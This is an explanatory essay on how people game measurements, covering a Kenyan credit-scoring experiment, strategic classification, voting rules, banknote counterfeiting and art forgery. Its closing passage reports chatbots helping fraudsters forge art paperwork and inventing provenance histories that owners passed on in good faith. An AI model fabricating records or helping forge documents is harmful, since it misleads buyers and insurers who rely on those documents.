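Calls received were more than twice as hard to increase as calls made, since somebody else has to make them. Texts received were only slightly harder to increase than texts sent, presumably because a text invites a reply. Complex statistics were also harder to change than simple totals. For example, to raise the number of texts sent on the quietest day of the week, a person has to send more on every day that would otherwise fall below the new minimum.

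Some of the highest cost estimates need careful interpretation. The estimated cost of lengthening the average call by a second is in the millions, compared with 0.035 for sending a text. The estimation method deliberately pulls uncertain results towards "no response", so a figure that large probably means that participants did not measurably lengthen their calls, though they may have been able to.

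People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 per cent easier on average. Observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as one at the 10th.

### A rule that expects manipulation

Take a rule that uses one behaviour. It pays *α* + *βx*, where *x* is the observed behaviour, *β* is the payment per unit and *α* is a constant. Let *x*₀ be the person's natural behaviour and *γ* their gaming ability. Manipulation costs them

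*c*(*x* − *x*₀)² ÷ 2*γ*

They will keep changing their behaviour until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which happens at

*x* = *x*₀ + *γβ* ÷ *c*

A standard regression ignores this response. If *y* is the amount the measurer would ideally pay someone, the regression chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *βx*₀)²

The robust method replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself will produce, and minimises the average of

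(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *γβ* ÷ *c*))²

Here *β* is both the weight on a behaviour and the incentive to change it. With several behaviours, *β* becomes a list of weights and *c* becomes a matrix, which can include cases where manipulating one behaviour makes it easier to manipulate another. Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate these interactions precisely enough to use them, so they set them to zero. They also limited each rule to three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen.

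For income, the two methods produced these weights, in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard rule would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters but barely changes the weight on calls, which are harder to manipulate.

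Dropping every behaviour that people can easily change would throw away useful information, because a behaviour can be both manipulable and informative. Many companies instead keep the rule secret and refit it as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting with invented data, in a case where manipulation does a lot of damage. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people responded. Each refitted rule looked accurate until people responded to it. After a thousand rounds, the weight on the most manipulable behaviour was still swinging between high and low, with errors above 1,000. The robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

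### What disclosure cost

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Each person faced either a standard or a robust rule, chosen at random, and a random subset saw the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

The results below combine all the traits. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual traits.

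| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3 per cent above that of the secret standard rule and about 11 per cent above its own error when secret. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the 9.3 per cent figure at about 8 per cent.

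Secrecy helped because people guessed the formula badly. The estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that reduced people's reward 61 per cent of the time among those who had not seen the formula, and in the direction that increased it 75 per cent of the time among those who had. A lender that keeps its formula secret is therefore relying on borrowers' mistakes, which may not last.

The advantage of the robust rules is statistically significant when all the traits are combined, but not for income alone. Phone use was also a poor guide to begin with, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. Björkegren and colleagues favoured traits for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably, so randomly chosen traits might have shown less damage from disclosure and less benefit from the robust rules.

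Much of the benefit came from allowing for differences in people's ability to game the rules. A version of the model that included how hard each behaviour was to manipulate on average, but ignored unexplained differences between people, predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody would manipulate their behaviour.

### Why more weight makes data less informative

If everyone manipulated their data by the same amount, the measurer could subtract that amount without losing information, but people differ in their ability to game a measurement. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which a decision-maker announces a rule and people then change their data in response.

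Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose natural score is at least 50. A loan is worth 10 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. If the lender requires 50, people with natural scores between 40 and 50 will raise their scores to qualify. A lender who expects this can require 60, and then only people with natural scores of 50 or more will find it worthwhile to qualify. The lender then picks the right people, but those just above 50 spend nearly the whole value of the loan to qualify.

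Now suppose that raising their score costs some applicants 0.5 per point and others 2. The first group can afford to add 20 points and the second only 5. With a requirement of 60, applicants in the first group get in if their original score was at least 40, while those in the second need at least 55. No single requirement sorts both groups correctly. Finding a good rule can also be computationally hard. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that designing a near-optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Hardt's group did find an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost.

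Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a measurer should give a score when people differ in their ability to game it. In their model, as in the Kenyan one, people raise their scores in proportion to that ability and to the weight on the score. The measurer wants to know the natural score but sees only the observed one.

In a small example, half the population has a natural score of 4 and half has a natural score of 6. Half of each group can game, and they raise their scores by twice the weight the measurer gives the score. Before anyone games, the observed score equals the natural score, so a naive measurer gives it a weight of 1. The gamers then add 2. People who cannot game still score 4 and 6, but gamers score 6 and 8, so someone who scores 6 could have a natural score of either 6 or 4. Even if the measurer subtracts the average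 increase of 1, every estimate is wrong by 1, which is no more accurate than guessing 5 for everyone.

The measurer could refit the rule to the new data, which gives a weight of 0.5. People then game the rule less, so the next refit gives 0.8, and after more rounds the weight settles at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this weight a fixed point because it best fits the data that people produce in response to it, but it is still not the most accurate weight.

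| Weight on the score | Average squared error | Weight that best fits the resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a weight of *β*, the error in this example is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term comes from giving the natural score too little weight, and the second from differences in gaming. Lowering the weight slightly from the fixed point reduces gaming but hardly worsens the fit to the existing data, because the fit is at its best there. Frankel and Kartik prove that, for linear rules, if the only fixed point is positive, the best weight lies between zero and that point. The example's calculation uses only averages and variances, so the same numbers hold when natural scores and gaming ability vary continuously and almost any score is ambiguous.

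The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once the measurer has set it at 0.59, an analyst who studies the new data will correctly report that 0.74 fits better, but switching to 0.74 would bring back the gaming. Competition makes restraint harder still, since a bank that uses credit data less than the data seem to justify will lose business to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore see the fixed point as a prediction of what competitive markets will do, and the lower weight as a possible aim for regulation.

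Gaming does not always reduce accuracy. If the people who find it easy are also those the measurer is looking for, gaming is a signal of the trait, as education is in Spence's model. In such cases, the method used in Kenya can put more weight on a manipulable behaviour if the connection appears in the training data.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain

A strategyproof rule goes further and removes any gain from a false report. Suppose five neighbours have to agree on the annual budget for a shared garden, and each wants it to be as close as possible to their own preferred figure. Their figures are $2,000, $4,000, $5,000, $6,000 and $9,000.

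If the budget is the mean of the reports, honest reporting gives 5.2, but the neighbour who wants 9 can get exactly that by reporting 28. If the budget is the median, honest reporting gives 5, and that neighbour can't raise it. Any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 would move it further from 9. The same reasoning applies in reverse to those who want less than 5, and the neighbour who wants 5 already has it, so nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

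This protection depends on a fixed list of participants. If someone adds four invented neighbours who each report 30, the median of the nine reports is 9. With six, it is 30. Keeping invented neighbours out is a separate problem from choosing the rule.

The median also resists manipulation only if people want a result close to their true value. A loan applicant usually wants the largest possible loan, whatever their true income. If the neighbour at 5 wanted the biggest budget, reporting 30 would raise the median to 6. When people report on themselves, all want the highest result and can lie without effort or penalty, the only strategyproof rule is one where a person's own report doesn't affect their result, which corresponds to a weight of zero in the table above.

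In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a more general limit for collective choices. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose one option from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite always wins.

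Suppose, for example, that four voters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If the option with the most first choices wins, A wins with four votes. But if the last two voters pretend that B is their favourite, B wins with five votes, which they prefer. By the theorem, no non-dictatorial voting method prevents this kind of manipulation for every possible set of rankings. The theorem does not establish how often such opportunities arise or how easily voters can spot them.

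The theorem doesn't apply to the garden budget because preferences there are restricted, so a neighbour who wants 9 can't prefer 2 to 5. It doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options because there is no third option. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is also strategyproof, but it relies on chance. Payments can also make a rule strategyproof. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a bid affects whether someone wins but not what they pay if they win, so they have no reason to bid more or less than the item is worth to them.

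### When manipulation gets easier

The costs measured in Nairobi are for people changing their own habits, mostly by hand, for a few dollars a week. Small errors in these costs are tolerable. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a measurer who overestimated every cost by a factor of two and ignored the interactions between behaviours. The robust rule's squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with nearly 4,000 for the standard rule.

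A more capable manipulator could change the costs by much more than that. If software could place calls at a tenth of the estimated cost, a typical person would make about 11 extra calls a week under the robust income rule, instead of about one. The damage would be worst if only some people had the software, because people would then differ more in their ability to game the rule.

In the example with natural scores of 4 and 6, suppose the gamers become ten times better at gaming their scores. A measurer who keeps the weight at 0.59 now has an average squared error of about 12, even after correcting for the average increase in scores. Ignoring the scores would give an error of 1. The best weight falls to about 0.16, which only reduces the error to 0.77. A rule designed when gaming was harder can therefore be much worse than ignoring the scores.

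The new costs are hard to forecast. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers with doctorates in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with those measured in the experiment. Market prices may help forecast the costs of some behaviours, since a fall in the price of calls makes extra calls cheaper by a known amount, but they can't be used to predict when someone will find a new method.

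According to a 2015 Bloomberg report that Björkegren and colleagues cite, a fraudster spent several months studying a lender's approval patterns, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. The experiment's participants had only one week per challenge and used their own phones. A measurer could repeat the experiment with skilled fraudsters or the best available software instead, but the resulting estimates of manipulation costs would hold only until someone found a cheaper method.

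## Banknotes and their counterfeiters

Unlike phone lenders, which have to score whatever behaviour their borrowers already produce, a central bank designs its own indicator and can replace the design when forgers learn to copy it. A banknote only has to show that the central bank issued it, but a shop assistant may have just a second or two to check.

### Why a note that costs cents can be worth $100

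A good counterfeit of a $100 bill costs much more to make than a real one. The United States prints each bill for 11.3 cents in paper, ink, labour and direct overheads, according to the Federal Reserve's *How much does it cost to produce currency and coin?* (2025).

Scale accounts for part of the difference. The 2025 budget also included $688.6 million for fixed printing costs, such as research, engraving and overheads. The U.S. Treasury reports a print order of about 4.8 billion notes for that year, so the fixed costs come to about 14 cents a note. A forger who spent a thousandth of the $688.6 million but printed only 10,000 notes would have fixed costs of about $69 a note.

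Good forgeries also require presses, inks and paper that are hard to obtain. Judson (2025) adds in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* that forgeries are difficult to distribute. A million dollars in hundreds weighs about 20 pounds, and people who discover a fake become wary of whoever supplied it, so a forger has to spread the notes ever more widely.

Central banks choose security features that anyone who accepts cash can test by touching or tilting the note, such as raised ink and foil that changes colour. People have a reason to check because whoever holds a fake when someone spots it bears the loss. Central banks refuse to reimburse victims on the grounds that this would encourage counterfeiting, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025). A Canadian grocer with a typical profit margin of 5 per cent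 has to sell about $2,000 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note.

### How forgers and the public respond to each other

*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models two linked contests. Forgers try to fool the people they pay, and those people try not to end up with a fake that somebody else will refuse. The earlier inequality for when faking is worthwhile took the detection rate as given, but in this model the rate depends on how good the fakes are and how carefully people check.

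Let *v* be the chance that one person's check catches a fake. It rises with the person's effort *e* and falls with the quality *q* of the fake. If fakes become twice as good, people must put in twice the effort to keep *v* the same.

A forger prints *x* notes with a face value of *N*. Making them costs *c*(*q*), and the expected legal penalty is *L*. The legal risk is substantial: the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the United States, estimates that close to 99 per cent of counterfeiting arrests end in conviction. If a fraction *f*(*v*) of the notes gets into circulation, the forger's profit is

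*xNf*(*v*) − *c*(*q*) − *L*

The forger chooses the quality that maximizes his expected profit. Anyone can take up forgery, so more people will do so while it is profitable, and their fakes will lead the public to check notes more carefully. This continues until the expected profit is zero.

An innocent person loses money only if they receive a fake, fail to notice it, and then offer it to someone who does notice. If *k* is the share of fakes among the notes people receive, and *d* is the chance that the next recipient spots one, each person chooses the effort that minimises

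*e* + *k*(1 − *v*)*dN*

A fake that nobody notices is as good as real money, so people have more reason to check their banknotes when others check too. If there were no fakes, they would have no reason to check. The share of fakes therefore settles at the level where people are just willing to check enough to remove the forgers' profit.

For a small example, suppose that production costs rise with the square of a fake's quality, that the effort of checking rises with the square of *v*, and that the expected penalty comes to 4 per fake. Police seize nothing, so every fake that the first recipient misses gets into circulation. The forger then does best by spending *Nv*/4 on making each one. Profit is zero when

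*N*(1 − *v*) = *Nv*/4 + 4

which gives *v* = 0.8(1 − 4/*N*). The last column below sets the rate for the 20 note at 100.

| Face value | Chance that a check catches a fake | Income per fake printed | Production cost per fake | Fakes found per million notes (20 note = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 4.20 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 10 | 48% | 5.20 | 1.20 | 92 |
| 20 | 64% | 7.20 | 3.20 | 100 |
| 50 | 74% | 13.20 | 9.20 | 78 |
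| 100 | 77% | 23.20 | 19.20 | 59 |
| 500 | 79% | 103.20 | 99.20 | 28 |

Nobody forges notes worth less than 4, because the income would not cover the penalty even if nobody checked. As notes increase in value, forgers make better fakes, but the public's effort to check them rises even more, so each check catches a larger share. Fakes become rare again among the highest-value notes because even a small chance of losing 500 makes people look closely.

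The model also predicts that when a feature is easier to check, people spend less effort checking and still catch more fakes. Heavier penalties reduce counterfeiting, but they also reduce checking, because people have less to fear from fakes.

### What American records show

Quercioli and Smith tested these predictions mainly on Secret Service records from 1995 to 2004. The records cover 5,594,062 fakes that police seized before the notes entered circulation and 8,541,972 "passed" fakes, which somebody had accepted.

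Fakes were rare among the lowest denominations, as the model predicts. Between 1990 and 2007, the number of passed fakes per million notes in circulation averaged about 2 for the $1 bill, 19 for the $5, 71 for the $10, 72 for the $20, 50 for the $50 and 81 for the $100. The model also predicts a decline at the highest denominations, which these figures do not show. Quercioli and Smith find that decline in the euro, where the €500 note's rate was less than a tenth of the €200 note's. That comparison is not conclusive, because people who keep large notes as savings seldom spend them, which also reduces the number of fakes found.

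Records from the Federal Reserve Banks, which receive worn and surplus notes from commercial banks, give the model better support. The share of fakes that got as far as the Federal Reserve was highest for the $1 bill and fell steadily up to the $50, even though fakes of small notes are the crudest and should be the easiest for shops and banks to catch. This makes sense if people hardly look at small notes. The share rose again for the $100, perhaps because commercial banks miss the best forgeries.

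The records also give an estimate of what it costs to make a fake. If forgers break even, the average cost of a fake, including the legal risk, equals the note's face value multiplied by the share of fakes that get into circulation. This comes to $3.37 for a $5 bill and $35.70 for a $100 bill. Fakes should sell on the street for no more than these amounts, and an official at the Bank of Canada told Quercioli and Smith that such prices were realistic.

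Scanners and colour printers changed counterfeiting in the 1990s. The table gives the percentage of passed counterfeit notes made digitally, excluding those from Colombia.

| Note | 1995 | 1998 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25 | 85 | 98 |
| $20 | 14 | 88 | 99 |
| $100 | 12 | 53 | 55 |

From 1970 to 1985, police seized about 90 per cent of known fakes before they entered circulation, but from 2000 to 2007 they seized only about 20 per cent. Quercioli and Smith estimate that the ratio of seized to passed notes has fallen by 90 per cent since 1970, while the rate of passed fakes has risen by 75 per cent.

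In the model, lower production costs lead forgers to make better fakes, which fool more people. This does not fit well with Judson's finding that nearly 90 per cent of fake US notes of $20 or less are crude ones that someone with minimal training could spot. Smaller operations may be part of the explanation, since a person who prints a few notes at home has no large stockpile for police to seize.

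### Canada's notes since the 1970s

Canada has replaced its notes several times, so we can see what a new design achieves. *The Canadian Journey*, by Moxley, Meubus and Brown, reports that in 1973 Canadians found more than 950 fakes for every million genuine $50 notes. The forgers were copying a 1954 series, which the Bank of Canada replaced with multicoloured notes whose underlying tints were hard to reproduce by offset printing, a common commercial process.

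Quercioli and Smith calculate that the rate of passed fakes then fell by 93 per cent for the $100 note and by 98 or 99 per cent for the $5, $10, $20 and $50. Some decline from a peak year is expected, but the Bank introduced the five notes at different times between 1970 and 1976, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall in each case.

Colour photocopiers arrived in the 1980s. The Bank responded with a foil patch that changed from gold to green when someone tilted the note. The patch had taken 16 years to develop and protected the larger notes for most of the 1990s.

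In 2001, a counterfeiting operation in Windsor, Ontario, began producing $100 notes with good paper, fluorescent elements and a copy of the patch. About 70,000 entered circulation. Soon after the press began reporting the case, 15 per cent of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, and shops elsewhere followed. As a result, honest customers had genuine notes refused.

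The Bank was already issuing a new series, but had chosen its features during budget cuts. It had planned to use a laminated material, but the supplier withdrew it in late 1999, so the Bank improvised with gold maple leaves in iridescent ink. By 2004, there were 1,292 fakes per million of the new $10 notes. The rate for all Canadian notes peaked that year at 470 per million, according to the consumer finance site lovemoney.

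The Bank of Canada issued $20, $50 and $100 notes with a holographic stripe in 2004 and later added the stripe to the smaller notes. The overall counterfeiting rate fell to 326 per million in 2005 and 221 in 2006, according to the Bank's *Annual Report 2006*. The report also credits police operations, stricter courts and better checking by retailers, so it is uncertain how much the new notes contributed. The stripe did not stop forgers for long. In 2008, they passed more than 63,700 copies of the striped $100 note.

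Polymer notes followed, starting in November 2011. They have transparent windows, one of which contains a holographic stripe visible from both sides. They cost 23 cents each, compared with 10 cents for the previous series, but last about four times as long. A $10 note from 2018 with further security features costs 27 cents.

The number of counterfeit Canadian notes passed fell from 62,418 in 2014 to 22,478 in 2024, or from 36 to 9 per million genuine notes. But the annual figures in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* do not show a steady decline.

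| Year | Passed | Seized before circulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 62,418 | 13,960 |
| 2015 | 16,445 | 3,967 |
| 2019 | 33,732 | 10,198 |
| 2022 | 15,332 | 53,630 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 46,988 |
| 2025 | 42,204 | 154,622 |

All of the fall came in the first year, and the number nearly doubled in 2025. That still implies a rate of about 17 per million, below the Bank's target of 30. Offset-printed fakes, including both passed and seized notes, rose from 65 in 2015 to 121,438 in 2025, so forgers are again using professional printing methods.

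### Figures for 2026

In CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026), a police spokesperson said the rise in Canada appeared to be continuing in early 2026. In February, the Nanaimo RCMP (2026) in British Columbia warned of fake $50 and $100 notes made of plastic similar to the real material, with a holographic sticker that peels off. On the east coast, the Nova Scotia RCMP (2026) described similar $50 notes. A year earlier, border officers had intercepted a package of such stickers, which the RCMP (2025) said came from China. Forgers who can order these stickers don't need equipment to imitate the holographic stripe themselves.

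Anyone who checks can still recognise these fakes easily. In both provinces, all the fake notes had identical serial numbers. The forgers seem to have aimed for a quality that gets past a busy cashier, which is consistent with the model.

In the euro area, by contrast, national authorities withdrew about 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2024, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 per million genuine notes, one of the lowest rates since the currency began. About 80 per cent of the fakes were €20 and €50 notes, and most fakes had either no security features or very poor imitations of them.

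*Weniger Falschgeld festgestellt* (2026) reports about 30,000 fakes in Germany in the first half of 2026, worth €1.75 million. Both the number and the value had fallen, according to n-tv's *Weniger Falschgeld in Deutschland im Umlauf* (2026). Rønn (2026) reports in *Kontanter er populære* that Denmark, which has its own currency, recorded more counterfeiting cases in those six months than in all of 2025.

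### Fakes that nobody counts

All these rates count only the fakes that somebody recognised, so a falling rate may just mean that fakes have become harder to spot.

Judson estimates the total for the United States in two ways. The first uses the rate at which the Federal Reserve found suspected fakes in the 2023 fiscal year, which was 7.6 per million $100 notes processed. If 60 per cent of all $100 notes were inside the country, that rate implies about $8.5 million in fake hundreds. This is probably too low, because commercial banks remove many fakes before they send notes to the Federal Reserve.

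The other method starts from the $102 million in fakes of all denominations that the Secret Service recorded that year. If a fake lasts about a month before someone catches it, roughly a twelfth of that amount is in circulation at any time. Allowing for the uncertainty in both methods, Judson puts the total at about $15 million, or one note in 80,000, and at most $30 million, or one in 40,000. The official estimate for 2005 was one in 10,000.

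Both calculations depend on detection. Judson assumes that the Federal Reserve recognises every fake it receives, and investigators can estimate how long fakes last only from the ones they find. A forgery good enough to get past the Federal Reserve's machines would not appear in either estimate. Its holders would not report it either, since each could spend it.

The "supernote" is a counterfeit $100 bill that Quercioli and Smith call the best ever made. They attribute it to North Korea and say that banks cannot detect it. By their account, the forgers bleached $1 bills and printed on them with the same intaglio process that the US government uses to produce raised ink. Restricting the supply of paper gave no protection, because anyone could get the genuine paper by bleaching a $1 bill.

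A state can also acquire the right presses, and its printers need not fear the police. The main remaining obstacles are distributing the notes and getting them past the issuer's inspections. Investigators eventually identified the supernote and gave it a catalogue number, so it was not a perfect copy, but the official records cannot rule out a better one.

### Replacing the notes

A new design makes the forger's investment obsolete. Suppose the equipment to copy a note costs $1 million and the forger makes $20,000 a month after other expenses. The forger needs 50 months to break even, so replacing the design every four years would make the business unprofitable, provided people stop accepting the old notes.

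People often keep accepting older banknotes after new ones are issued. Nearly three-quarters of the Canadian fakes found in 2006 were copies of older series, and in 2002 and 2003 forgers passed copies of notes that had long been out of use. Jamaica went further than Canada and ended the legal-tender status of its cotton notes in July 2025, after introducing polymer ones. Copies of the cotton notes still made up most of the fakes found that year (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

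Replacing banknotes also takes time and money. The Bank of Canada announced its polymer series five years before issuing the first note and spent nearly $20 million developing it. Banks, retailers, and vending and gaming machine operators spent an estimated $100 million adapting their equipment. Spencer (2011), in *Paying with Polymer*, concludes that an issuer should bring out better notes before counterfeiting becomes a problem, because public confidence is slow to return. Spencer also expected Canada to issue new series more often than in the past.

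The Bank of Canada has not kept to that plan for the $20 note. It introduced the polymer version in late 2012 and says the replacement will enter circulation in late February 2027. The number of fake $20 notes passed rose from 2,911 in 2024 to 12,897 in 2025. A new $5 note will follow the new $20, and work has begun on security features for the $50 and $100, according to the Bank's *Annual Report 2025*.

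This defence depends on an authority that can decide what counts as genuine and get everyone to adopt the new version. Nobody has that authority over cover letters, although an individual employer can ask for something else. The issuer also needs a feature that ordinary people can recognise and forgers cannot yet copy. Canada's experience suggests that such features can be hard to find and may protect notes for only a few years.

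An issuer that replaces a note only when the counterfeiting rate rises may never replace one whose forgeries it cannot detect. Issuing new designs on a fixed schedule avoids this problem because it does not depend on detecting forgeries. It would still fail against a forger with a state's resources who can copy each new design as soon as it appears.

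## Forged paintings and forged documents

Buyers of old paintings have to infer who made them. A dead painter can't say what the genuine works look like or change their design when forgers catch up, as a central bank can with its banknotes. Sula's *New Tools for Old Problems* lists three kinds of evidence that buyers use. Connoisseurship is the judgement of an expert who has studied hundreds or thousands of the artist's works. Provenance is the record of who has owned the painting since it left the studio. Scientific analysis tests the materials, for instance to check whether a pigment existed in the artist's lifetime.

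A forger with talent and practice can imitate a style, and can invent a history of ownership using stationery and a plausible story. Materials are harder to fake because the forger has to find ones that really are old.

### Dating the oil in the paint

Hendriks and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, tested a painting in the style of American folk art, signed "Sarah Honn" and dated 5 May 1866. Robert Trotter had admitted in court that he painted it in 1985, so the researchers knew its true date before they tested it.

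Radiocarbon dating relies on carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon present in tiny amounts in the air. Plants absorb it while they grow. After they die it decays at a constant rate, so the amount left indicates their age. Canvas and painting oil both come from plants, so the method can date both. Early versions of the test used up tens of grams of material, which no owner of a valuable painting would allow. Hendriks and colleagues needed one canvas fibre and a chip of paint weighing less than 200 micrograms.

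The researchers took the paint chip from a spot that contained only mineral pigments, because plant-based or synthetic colours would have added carbon of their own. ETH Zurich's *Exposing modern forgers* (2019) reports that chemical cleaning then left about 10 micrograms of pure carbon. The laboratory burns the sample to carbon dioxide, turns the gas into a beam of charged carbon atoms and accelerates the beam until carbon-12 and carbon-14 separate, according to Physics Today's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* (2019).

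The canvas dated from some time between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, a range that includes 1866. The range is wide because the level of carbon-14 in the air varied a good deal before 1950. The oil, however, contained more carbon-14 than any plant could have absorbed in 1866, because Trotter had put modern paint on an old canvas.

The extra carbon-14 came from above-ground nuclear weapons tests. Neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, roughly doubling its atmospheric level by the mid-1960s. The level then fell as oceans and plants absorbed the excess. This rise and fall is called the bomb pulse. Any level below the peak occurred once during the rise and again during the fall, so a measurement usually gives two possible dates. The seeds for Trotter's oil grew either between 1958 and 1961 or between 1983 and 1989. Both ranges rule out 1866, and Trotter's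 confession fits the later one.

Old canvases are fairly easy to find. Forgers can even reuse old paint, but according to ETH Zurich's account, they still have to mix it with a new binder. To pass this test, a forger would need oil from before the nuclear tests or some way of disguising new oil.

A forger might disguise new oil paint by adding a petroleum product. These products contain almost no carbon-14, so even a trace makes a sample look older. If new oil has a fifth more carbon-14 than old oil, replacing a sixth of the sample's carbon with petroleum carbon cancels the excess. Contamination already distorts dates by accident. *Compound Specific Radiocarbon (14C) Dating of Our Colorful Past* (Hendriks and Portmann, 2022) describes a 1931 landscape whose green paint appeared about 200 years older than its canvas because it contained traces of a synthetic dye made from coal tar. In another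 case, undetected paraffin spoiled the result. Laboratories can look for such substances with other instruments, but restorers have treated a large share of museum paintings, so finding a petroleum product doesn't prove that a forger put it there.

Hendriks and Portmann also note that no radiocarbon laboratory offered routine dating of binders when they wrote. The test is slow and expensive, and a forger in 2022 could reasonably expect that nobody would run it. It is also getting weaker, because the carbon-14 excess has been shrinking since the 1960s, and once it is gone, newly pressed oil will no longer stand out. Researchers have extended the method to lead white, a pigment that European painters used for centuries. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment* reports successful dating of lead white in medieval paintings, which gives forgers a second material to match.

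### What a passed test is worth

Testing a work's materials can refute its claimed date but can't confirm who made it. Even if Trotter's oil had dated from the 1860s, that would not have shown that Sarah Honn painted the picture, because a pupil, rival or copyist of the time would have used similar oil.

How much a pass should reassure a buyer depends on how many forgeries would fail. Suppose that half of the paintings a laboratory receives are forgeries, that genuine ones always pass, and that the test catches a fraction *r* of the forgeries. The chance that a painting which passes is genuine is then

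1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If the test catches 90 per cent of forgeries, a pass raises the chance that the work is genuine from 50 to 91 per cent. If forgers have learned to beat the test and it catches only 20 per cent, a pass raises the chance to 56 per cent. A failure is equally strong evidence of forgery in both cases. Forgers who learn to beat a test therefore make a pass weaker evidence without changing what a failure shows, and a buyer who sees only a pass can't tell how much weaker it has become.

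According to Hendriks and Portmann, laboratories have mostly dated the canvas or panel, because it is easier to sample than the paint. Trotter's forgery would have passed a test that dated only the canvas or panel.

### Four forgers and how they were exposed

Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whose own work critics found old-fashioned, imitated both the style and the materials of older paintings. Stein reports in *When Imitation is Not Flattery* that he mixed his own paints, made brushes like those of the period, worked on old canvases and baked the results to produce cracks. He chose to forge Vermeer, and because only about 34 Vermeers survive, experts had little to compare his pictures with. He painted his best-known forgery, *The Supper at Emmaus*, in 1937. Experts did not catch him, but after the war the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring,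 and he confessed to forgery to escape a charge of treason.

From 1986, John Myatt painted about 200 pictures in the style of nine modern artists, using household emulsion mixed with a lubricating jelly so that they dried quickly. A competent test of the paint would have exposed them as fakes, but his accomplice, John Drewe, made such a test seem unnecessary by forging the provenance. Drewe gained access to the archives of the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London, and its letterhead soon appeared in his files. At the National Art Library he took apart a 1955 exhibition catalogue, added photographs of Myatt's pictures, sewed it up again and put it back on the shelf. A buyer who checked Drewe's story at the library would have found it confirmed. The scheme lasted nine years, until Drewe's former partner went to the police.

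Mark Landis reduced the chance that anyone would check his forgeries. He posed as a Jesuit priest and donated them to American museums, imitating artists who were respectable but not famous. More than fifty museums accepted them over about three decades. In 2008, Matthew Leininger, a curator in Oklahoma City, became suspicious and assembled enough documents to expose him. Landis had taken no money and claimed no tax deductions, and prosecutors never charged him.

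| Forger | Evidence faked | What exposed the forgeries | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Meegeren | Style and materials | His own confession | About 8 years |
| Myatt and Drewe | Style and ownership records | An informant | 9 years |
| Landis | Style and the donor's identity | A curator who compared records | About 30 years |

None of these forgers failed because an expert could see that a picture was wrong. They put their effort into whichever evidence buyers relied on. Van Meegeren concentrated on the paint and Drewe on the documents, while Landis relied on museums seldom investigating gifts.

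### Certificates written by AI

Drewe had to talk his way into archives. Others forged papers in bulk. Italian investigators who raided six European workshops found 450 counterfeit certificates and 50 fraudulent stamps along with more than 1,000 works, according to Stein. Since then, language models have made it possible to write the text of such documents with almost no effort.

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that insurers were receiving AI-written paperwork for artworks, a story summarised in Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*. Olivia Eccleston, a fine art broker at the insurance firm Marsh, said that chatbots were helping fraudsters forge sales invoices, valuations, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity. Some owners asked a chatbot to search historical records for their painting and, in good faith, passed on a history it had made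 up.

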